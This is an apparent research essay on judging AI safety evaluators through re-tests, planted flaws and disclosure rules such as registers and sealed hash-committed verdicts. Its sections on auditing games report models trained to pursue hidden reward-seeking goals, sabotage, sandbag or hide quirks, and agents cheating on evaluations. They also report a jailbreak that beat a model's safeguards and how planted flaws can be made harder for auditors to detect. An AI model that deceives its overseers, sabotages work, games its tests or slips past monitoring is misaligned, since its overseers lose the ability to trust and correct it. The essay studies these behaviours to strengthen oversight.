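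The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was only slightly above. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour only at plants that expected a serious penalty.

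### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. They therefore can't say for certain what effect each part had, but they have some clues.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. When this pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that the pay caused the jump, although something else could have changed at the start of that year.

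The evidence that the back-checks helped on their own is weaker. In the final round, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. They may have realised that a re-test could happen anywhere.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Some audit firms (15 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer readings within the limit at reformed plants. If extra income had made them more honest, they should have reported more honestly at both kinds of plant. This comparison also makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted better auditors.

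No separate evidence exists for random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks would have been weak without random assignment, because plants would still have looked for lenient auditors and given them business. Their argument is plausible, so an AI re-testing programme that let developers choose their evaluators might omit an essential part of the reform. The fall in pollution also cannot be attributed to any single part, since it presumably came from the more truthful reports that the whole package produced.

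The Gujarat auditors' work was also easier to check than that of most AI evaluators, because a back-checker could measure the same pollutant with the same standard equipment, and the limit was a number. The experiment is good evidence that re-testing, combined with better incentives, reduces false reporting, but it is weaker evidence about honest mistakes of judgement. Duflo and colleagues add that the gains might shrink over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

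### New York's hiring algorithms

A re-check in New York concerned AI more directly, though it examined a regulator's work. A city law requires employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 report.

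Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Their firm advises employers on such audits, so it has some interest in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

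The Comptroller's staff were reviewing the department's evaluation, so this was not a blind re-test. The 32 companies were not a random sample either, because they came from lists in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The figures also don't give an agreement rate, because one company could account for several of the 17 problems.

No one has established that all 17 were real violations. Timko and Schmidt report that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to fully investigate all the potential violations. But it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. Even if the Comptroller was too strict in half the cases, the department missed many violations. The Comptroller could check the department's work partly because the law required companies to publish their results.

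### Repeated tests of AI models

Government institutes have repeated some tests of AI models, mainly to improve their methods. In October and November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They all used the same school mathematics problems and gave the model eight worked examples. Singapore's first result was 89.9 per cent, the UK's was 94.8 per cent and the US's was 96.4 per cent, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

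The three teams then shared their code and logs. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and to limits on output length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, for which the teams had deliberately written different prompts, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent. The American team got the highest score after spending extra time on its prompts and telling the model to reason step by step.

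A blind re-test would have exposed both gaps without explaining them. The teams could explain them only because they looked at each other's work. To find such gaps and explain them, an organiser can have each team submit its result in secret, then compare the results, and only afterwards let the teams exchange logs.

A larger exercise in July 2025 involved eight countries and the European Commission. In one part, people and two AI judges assessed whether AI agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one AI judge disagreed with the human verdicts in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent.

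These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. The people passed roughly 35 per cent of the agents' attempts. If the better judge passed a similar share, chance agreement would be about 55 per cent, and its 77 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.5. The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that people sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript showed harm.

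Another part of the exercise tested two models on hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task. On one benchmark, the first model solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the second did so on 45. Two evaluators who each tried these tasks once could easily have reached opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. Each company used its own internal tests, so they did not repeat the same evaluation. OpenAI (2025) warned against exact comparisons, partly because testers had originally written one set of its prompts to break OpenAI's own models, and those prompts might have missed the weak points of Anthropic's Claude models.

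VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found models trained to reason, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists o4-mini among the models more willing to cooperate with misuse, alongside the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These findings may not conflict, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with some harmful requests that are stated plainly, but only a shared test could settle whether they do.

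OpenAI also found mistakes in its own scoring. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models at first appeared to do worse than o3, but they did about equally well once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors. A re-test with the same grader would have repeated those errors and reached the same wrong result.

More recent models have also had several outside evaluators, but often for different purposes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes two outside evaluations of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities and found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Apollo Research tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release, and found little sign that it would. Neither evaluator's findings could confirm or contradict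 the other's. The same was true when METR and Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Why honest evaluators get different results

OpenAI's guidance gives several reasons why competent evaluators can disagree about the same model. One is that they may use different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important details. An evaluator with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

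The computing budget can matter just as much. In one set of hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the results at 100 million tokens were a lower bound on what the models could do.

The way an evaluator scores the same runs can also change the result a lot. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

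Other differences come from the model's behaviour during the test. It may refuse some tasks, already know the answers, or realise someone is testing it. Apollo saw at least moderate signs of this awareness in 52 per cent of samples from its test of deliberate underperformance, and in none of the comparison samples. Some tasks may also be impossible because a file is missing or a scoring rule is unfair.

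Finally, evaluators can disagree by chance. If a model does something dangerous in 10 per cent of attempts, an evaluator that makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Two equally careful evaluators making ten attempts each would disagree about 45 per cent of the time on whether the behaviour occurs. With 50 attempts each, they would disagree only about 1 per cent of the time.

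What the organiser should keep fixed depends on whether it wants to check a measurement or judge an evaluator.

| Condition | To check a measurement | To judge an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and safeguards | Fixed | Fixed |
| Question and definition of a flaw | Fixed | Fixed |
| Access, time and computing budget | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks, prompts and harness | Fixed | Each team chooses |
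| Scoring method | Fixed | Each team chooses |

If the second team repeated the first team's test exactly, the re-test would expose mistakes in execution, such as an incorrectly set output limit, but it would inherit any weakness in the test's design. Choosing good tasks and drawing out a model's abilities are a large part of an evaluator's skill, so a re-test meant to judge that skill has to leave those choices to the second team. Both teams should still have equal access and budget, because a second team with ten times the budget would probably find more even if it were no more skilled.

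OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run a baseline test of its models' capabilities through Codex, its software for coding agents. Using the same software makes results easier to compare, but evaluators who ran only this test would all share any blind spots Codex has. OpenAI describes this as a minimum, so they are free to go further. The guidance also doesn't specify how to evaluate misalignment, which is much of what Apollo and METR are now studying inside AI developers.

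### Repeating a confidential evaluation

Anyone can re-test an open model, and outsiders can often re-test a public one through the developer's ordinary service. OpenAI tested the Claude models this way, although Anthropic also relaxed some safeguards for the test. Re-testing an unreleased model is much harder because the developer has to keep the exact version, give the second team the same access and agree to the re-test. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the first evaluator would also need OpenAI's consent to share its findings with the organiser.

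The developer should consent to re-testing before the first evaluation begins. If it could decide afterwards, it would have little reason to allow a re-test after a favourable verdict, but good reason to want one after an unfavourable verdict. Re-tests would then mostly check critical reports and would rarely catch an evaluator that had been too lenient.

Some kinds of evaluation are also easier to repeat. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, estimates that simple automated tests take a few days to run. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, takes much more work, and the institute usually tested each scenario only once. Interviews inside a developer would be even harder to repeat, because employees would already know the questions and might have prepared better answers. A re-test of an embedded evaluation would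 probably have to focus on models, transcripts and documents.

Several organisations could arrange confidential re-tests:

- A developer could start at once, because it controls the models and already works with several evaluators. But it could also choose which evaluations to repeat and keep embarrassing results private.
- A developer's board committee would be somewhat more independent. OpenAI's, for example, could ask another evaluator to examine the same question as Transluce, though it would learn only about evaluators that work with OpenAI.
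- An accreditation body, such as the one Brundage and colleagues propose, could draw a random sample across developers and require consent as a condition of taking part. This would be the best arrangement, but nobody has set up such a body.
- Government institutes have the skills and some experience of testing models before release. They are evaluators themselves, though, so someone else would have to re-test their work.

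The government network that ran the joint exercises agrees that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But its members have not settled what information evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The organiser could publish how often two teams agreed without publishing the evaluations or revealing how a model works. But readers would learn little about an evaluator from that rate alone, because 90 per cent agreement can result from good work, shared blind spots or two teams that pass almost everything. The organiser should publish four counts for each named evaluator, as in the first table: how often both teams reported a flaw, only the first did, only the second did, and neither did. It should also state how it chose the cases, what access the teams had, and which team proved right when they disagreed.

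Readers could use these counts to calculate kappa and see whether an evaluator more often missed flaws or raised false alarms. The counts could still embarrass a developer if the evaluator had only one client, since readers would know whose flaws they described. The organiser could avoid this by waiting to publish them until it had re-tested the evaluator's work for several developers.

If an evaluator completes 20 evaluations a year and the organiser re-tests one in five, it will take five years to collect 20 comparisons. If the teams agree in 17 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. That is precise enough to detect false reporting on the scale found in Gujarat, but not to rank evaluators that are all fairly good.

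## Whether finding planted flaws predicts finding real ones

A re-test can't expose a flaw that both teams miss, but an organiser who planted the flaw knows it is there. The weakness of this method, called seeding, is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### The arithmetic of seeding

Suppose an organiser hides 20 flaws in a developer's monitoring software and an evaluator finds 16 of them. The evaluator's detection rate for planted flaws is 80 per cent, but with only 20 flaws the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent.

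The evaluator also reports 40 flaws that nobody planted, and the developer confirms that they are all real. Software testers have a way to estimate how many others there are, which Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s:

real flaws in total = real flaws found / detection rate for planted flaws

That gives 40 / 0.8 = 50 real flaws in total, so ten remain. At the two ends of the confidence interval, about 4 or about 28 would remain.

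The estimate assumes that the evaluator finds real flaws as easily as planted ones. If real flaws are harder to find, many more remain.

| Chance of finding a real flaw | Real flaws in total | Real flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |

The evaluator has found 16 planted flaws and 40 real ones in every row, so the organiser can't tell from the exercise which row is true.

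Ranking evaluators needs a weaker assumption than estimating how many real flaws remain. If every evaluator finds real flaws half as often as planted ones, the organiser will badly underestimate the number remaining but will still rank the evaluators correctly. The ranking goes wrong only if some evaluators are especially good at finding planted flaws.

### Planted and real bugs in software

The most direct comparison comes from computer security. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Fuzzers look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, a system that inserts them automatically.

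Some of the target programs also contained real bugs that other people had already reported. The fuzzers found none of these 50 bugs, 46 of which were in a database program and a program that analyses network traffic. In the same two programs, the fuzzers found 83 of the 132 planted bugs.

Bundt and colleagues think fuzzers found the planted bugs more easily than the real ones because of where the bugs were. LAVA runs a program on a sample input, records which code the program executes, and inserts bugs along that path. Fuzzers mostly explore the same path, but the real bugs tended to be far from it. Many planted bugs also had a simple trigger, such as one particular number in the input, which some fuzzers could find with a list of numbers taken from the program. Bugs planted by newer versions of LAVA were harder to find, but still much easier to find than the real ones.

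This is strong evidence against using planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. It is much weaker evidence about whether planted bugs can rank fuzzers, because all eight fuzzers found none of the real bugs. Even on the planted ones, no fuzzer beat the others in every test.

### Games with altered models

AI researchers use seeding in auditing games. One team trains a concerning behaviour into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call the altered models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals.

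In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. One unsuccessful team is weak evidence that access made the difference, since that team may just have been less skilled or less lucky.

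Later work supports the explanation about access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. A single investigator won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the win rate to 42 per cent. In another 2025 exercise, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that hid their abilities.

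AuditBench itself is a much larger collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It was allowed up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if any of them was right.

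The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with the results of the 2025 game. One possible reason is that AuditBench's investigator could not search the training data.

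Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who chose tools by practising on the easy models would probably have done better on the hard ones with plain conversation alone.

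AuditBench also leaves out false alarms. It has no sound models, and the investigator loses nothing by making nine wrong guesses.

A smaller game at Anthropic in January 2026 did include benign models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who normally helps to check Anthropic's models before release had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had run with the models. The researcher classified all five correctly, estimating at least a 97 per cent chance that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than a 50 per cent chance for each benign model.

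Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three models. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations and averaged their scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is encouraging, but three saboteurs is a very small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 44 to 100 per cent. Treutlein and colleagues also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they acknowledge that subtle underperformance would be much harder to catch.

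*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) plants false claims in the records of AI-run research and scores an automated auditor on how many it identifies. In a separate experiment, machine-learning researchers have an hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent, some with help from an automated auditor. Comparing the two groups should show whether a tool that finds planted errors on its own also helps people find errors.

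### The same flaw, planted differently

The AuditBench results could partly reflect how strongly each model showed its planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small open models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in conversations about the military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made 61 models this way, using seven training methods, and 96 more that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers.

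One tool Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, an AI model that describes another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent in those that learned from another trained model. Quirks were also usually among the hardest to identify when the researchers mixed them into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. The ranking of training methods by difficulty usually changed when they used a different quirk or underlying model.

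Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found no fixed relationship between how realistic a planted flaw is and how hard it is to find, so an organiser cannot correct for realism by a set amount. They examined 163 models with a planted medical bias involving a patient's race, sex or age. A tool that reads internal activity recovered more about the bias from race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less from sex-biased models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

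An organiser can't estimate how hard real flaws are to find by testing auditors on one set of planted flaws and applying a standard discount. A detection rate from a single planting method applies mainly to that method. Scores that stay high across several methods are better evidence of skill, and the gap between the best and worst scores gives some idea of how far the score on a real flaw could differ.

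### When the testers don't know

In all of these games the investigators knew they were playing. Forensic laboratories have tried testing analysts without telling them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center makes up samples that look like ordinary casework and submits them through the usual channels. The programme covers six areas, including drugs, firearms and fingerprints, and runs alongside the announced proficiency tests that the laboratory needs for accreditation. From 2015 to 2018 analysts completed 901 blind samples and recognised only 51, or about 6 per cent, as tests.

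*Blind testing in firearms* reports on Houston's examiners, who compare bullets and cartridge cases to see whether they came from the same gun. In 51 blind cases, the examiners gave no answers that the laboratory judged unsatisfactory, but they called about 40 per cent of the comparisons inconclusive even though the correct answer was a definite match or non-match. An AI evaluator could also avoid mistakes by declining to give a verdict, so an organiser should publish how often each evaluator does this.

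Announced tests encourage extra care, arrive with different packaging and paperwork, and are often too easy. A study of drug testing suggests that announcing a test can make a large difference. In 1985 Hugh Hansen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control reported sending disguised samples to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from zero to 100 per cent across the laboratories. They concluded that laboratories took greater care over samples they knew to be tests.

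Peer reviewers also miss most planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* summarises a study in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30 per cent. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a similar result and adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one.

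These reviewers were more aware of being studied than Houston's analysts were. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal had asked them to participate, so they presumably knew they were in a study. If that made them more careful, their ordinary reviews may be even worse.

Knowing that there are errors can also make them easier to find. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an experiment in which the AI model GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to look for errors. Looking for flaws is already AI evaluators' job, so announcing a test would probably affect their effort more than what they look for.

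*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful planted-error test of 12 AI systems. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, with at most four in any copy of a paper. Each system also reviewed unaltered copies, and most had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent.

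The weakest systems, two small models built for reviewing papers, found less than 3 per cent of the errors in both astrophysics and machine learning. The order at the top differed between the fields. In astrophysics, Skepthical, the group's own system, came first with 70.6 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions (61.3 per cent). In machine learning, GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 per cent and Skepthical 76.7, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Planted errors can probably separate competent reviewers from very weak ones, but a lead of a few points may not hold in another field, and may not extend to real errors either.

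### The fake hip

An ordinary proficiency test can't show whether an evaluator would keep quiet about a flaw to please a client. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested for this by inventing a client.

Medical devices sold in the European Union need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented an all-metal hip implant based on a device recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

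Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* records that the implant got provisional approval in Slovakia and later in the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body said they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. According to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*, the journalists disclosed the flaw in their own dossier, which stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal in the body.

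The journalists may not have taken the application equally far with all 14 organisations they approached, so the two approvals don't give a failure rate. SGS, one of the certifiers involved, replied that it would have caught the problem in its technical review and denied the implant a certificate, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The journalists' test couldn't show whether that was true. They also submitted no sound implant for comparison. The investigation is still good evidence that some certifiers were willing to overlook a serious problem in front of them. Within days, regulators promised a major overhaul of the British rules, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012).

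A fake client would have trouble fooling METR or Apollo Research, because only a few companies can build the most capable models and evaluators know people at most of them. It would be easier to send a commercial evaluator a flawed safety case from a small company.

For an embedded evaluation, the developer would have to plant the flaw, for instance by switching off an alert or altering a record that the evaluators would normally see. Evaluators could agree to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen. Before planting each flaw, the developer should give a sealed description of it to someone outside the company. Otherwise, the developer could claim to have planted an embarrassing real flaw that the evaluators found.

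### How evaluators could score well without being good

An evaluator might recognise a planted flaw by its side effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 altered models and found that training on a narrow subject changed their internal activity even when they read unrelated text. Compared with investigators that could only converse with the models, an AI investigator that could see these changes did more than twice as well at identifying the training's general aim and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

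Altered models can also behave oddly in conversation. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models each question 20 times. One model, which other researchers had trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. The unaltered model gave the same description every time. An evaluator could notice that such a model had been altered without being good at finding a schemer that behaves consistently.

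One remedy is to retrain the sound models too, so that odd behavior doesn't reveal which models are flawed. In Anthropic's sabotage game, the two benign models had also had extra training and behaved worse than the company's public models. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that finding the saboteurs would have been trivial if the benign models had behaved as well as the public ones.

Another remedy is to mix ordinary material into the training that plants the flaw. This removed most of the telltale changes in internal activity in the 2025 study, but Szablewski and colleagues had less success. In eight comparisons using their activation oracle, mixing made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four.

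Evaluators who practise on published collections such as AuditBench may also learn the habits of the people who made them, even without intending to cheat. Fuzzers can exploit LAVA's simple triggers in a similar way. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed its AI investigator on the same game it used to test it, so the 13 and 42 per cent figures may overstate the investigator's success. An organiser can reduce the problem by using new flaws each time and asking several groups to plant them.

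It is harder to answer the objection that organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested three AI auditors on the records of five runs in which AI agents had cheated on their evaluations. Nobody had planted the cheating, and the auditors caught it in all 15 checks. They reported no cheating in 120 checks of other runs. But their instructions listed four kinds of cheating to look for, which the researchers had based on a pilot study that included the same five runs. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the auditors can recognise familiar kinds of cheating, but little evidence that they would notice a new kind.

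Organisers can make tests less predictable by asking people outside the field to invent some of the flaws, but they can't plant a flaw nobody has imagined. Tests with planted flaws are more trustworthy for gaps in monitoring software, whose common forms people know fairly well, than for the first model that actually schemes.

### A study that would measure transfer

An organiser could test directly whether skill with planted flaws transfers to real ones:

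1. Collect real flaws that somebody has confirmed. Developers could supply old checkpoints with a dangerous behaviour that they later corrected, records of agents that cheated, and copies of monitoring systems with gaps that came to light later.
2. Plant flaws of the same kinds in similar systems, using several methods and levels of difficulty. Add sound systems, and retrain any sound models as well.
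3. Give each evaluator a random mixture of these systems, with the same access and time, and tell nobody who deals with the evaluators which systems are which.
4. Calculate each evaluator's detection rate for planted flaws, its detection rate for real flaws and its false-alarm rate.

If evaluators found 80 per cent of planted flaws and 40 per cent of real ones, organisers of similar tests would know to use the third row of the seeding table instead of the first. The correlation between the two rates across evaluators would show whether those who find more planted flaws also find more real ones.

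The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose evaluators find 60 per cent of flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between evaluators, and the true correlation between their detection rates for planted and real flaws is 0.8. If each evaluator examined 20 flaws of each kind, luck would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.54, and the organiser would need about 25 evaluators for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation. With 60 flaws of each kind, about 14 evaluators would be enough.

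Few organisations evaluate the most capable models, so the organiser would probably have to test individual researchers or small teams. AI investigators could enlarge the sample cheaply, but results for them might not apply to people. Anthropic warns that its own AI investigators sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation.

The collection of real flaws would also be biased, because it could include only flaws that somebody had found, and the ones nobody notices are presumably harder to find. An organiser could reduce this bias by favouring flaws that were found by accident, or after an evaluator had passed the system.

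Researchers could run a cheaper version now on AI systems that review scientific papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) assembled 1,225 papers withdrawn by their authors because of a critical error, each with a note explaining the error. Researchers could give these papers to the 12 systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested and compare the scores with those for planted errors. The main difficulty is that all the papers had been withdrawn by September 2024, so newer AI models may have been trained on the explanations. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing papers too recent to be in any of their models' training data. The comparison would likewise need recently withdrawn papers.

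## Which disclosure rules would hold evaluators to account

Re-tests and planted flaws can show how good an evaluator is, but they hold it to account only if someone who can act on the results sees them. Six kinds of rule would give other people evidence about evaluators.

| Rule | What it reveals | To whom | When | Failure it exposes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every evaluation begun | Evaluator, developer, dates, general question and outcome | The public | On the first day, with an update at the end | Missing reports |
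| Disclosure of conditions | Access, refusals, redactions and payment | The public | At the end of each evaluation | Confident verdicts based on weak access |
| Third-party scores | Results of re-tests and seeded-flaw tests | The public | Every year | Missed flaws and false alarms |
| Full results to a regulator or pooled archive | Reports, drafts and transcripts | Officials or approved researchers | At the end of each evaluation | Findings that the evaluator left out |
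| Delayed release | The full report | The public | After a fixed period, such as two years | Verdicts that later events contradict |
| Sealed verdicts | A fingerprint now and a short verdict later | The public | On the day of the verdict, then on a fixed date | Overconfidence, and predictions rewritten afterwards |

### Registers and delayed release

An evaluator would enter each evaluation in a public register on the day it got access, giving the developer's name, the general question and the planned end date. When the evaluation ended, the evaluator would add whether it had reported a serious flaw and whether the report was public. Readers could then count the evaluations that had no public report.

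Medicine provides good evidence that such a list is useful. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the agency considered 51 per cent positive. Turner and colleagues could identify the missing trials only because the agency had a list of registered trials.

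A list isn't enough without enforcement. US law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41 per cent of these trials had reported on time, and that the government had never fined anyone for being late.

The register could also hold the evaluator's plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, has evaluators write down their plan in advance, then document and justify any departure from it. If an evaluator planned to test for five kinds of sabotage but reported on only three, readers could ask about the other two.

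Delayed release would give readers detailed verdicts to score, which a register does not. The developer would agree in advance that the full report becomes public after, say, two years, except for passages that would still be dangerous or give away a trade secret. The release shouldn't depend on whether the developer has fixed the problems the evaluator found. Audit firms in the United States can keep some criticisms private for good by fixing the problems within a year, and a similar rule in AI would hide the findings that best demonstrate an evaluator's skill. Someone would also have to keep a working copy of the model so that others could check the verdicts.

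### How a sealed verdict works

A sealed verdict lets an evaluator commit to a prediction now and reveal it later. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a text. For example, the widely used formula SHA-256 turns "abc" into 64 characters beginning ba7816bf. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

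1. The evaluator writes a short verdict that someone could later score, such as "This version of the model will escape from the test environment in fewer than one in 100 attempts. Confidence: 90 per cent."
2. It adds a long random number to the text. Otherwise anyone could guess a few likely verdicts, compute their fingerprints and see which one matched.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and the date somewhere it can't alter them later, such as the public register.
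4. It gives the text and the random number to a trustee, so that it can't lose or withhold an embarrassing verdict.
5. On an agreed date, the trustee publishes both. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches.

A matching fingerprint proves that the text has existed unchanged since the fingerprint was published, but not that the verdict was right or that the evaluator ran any tests. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests for AI agents, two reviewers separately classified 96 records and agreed on every one, and the researchers fingerprinted the review records. The researchers acknowledge that readers must still take their word for who the reviewers were, whether the reviewers worked independently and what they knew.

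An evaluator could also seal contradictory verdicts and open only the ones that came true. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed lists would cover every possible combination of answers, so one list would be entirely correct. The register can prevent this by accepting only one fingerprint per evaluation, as long as the trustee opens every sealed list.

Sealing a verdict until a set date doesn't help if the verdict is too vague to score, as Apollo Research's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was. The developer also has to agree to the date before the evaluation starts, because under terms like OpenAI's from 2025, the verdict is the developer's confidential information.

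### What evaluators disclose now

The rule evaluators already follow most often is to disclose the conditions of their work. In autumn 2026 METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic within about nine weeks, each under different terms. For its September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) wrote a draft that Anthropic could review and edit, then signed off on the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but had redacted nothing. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

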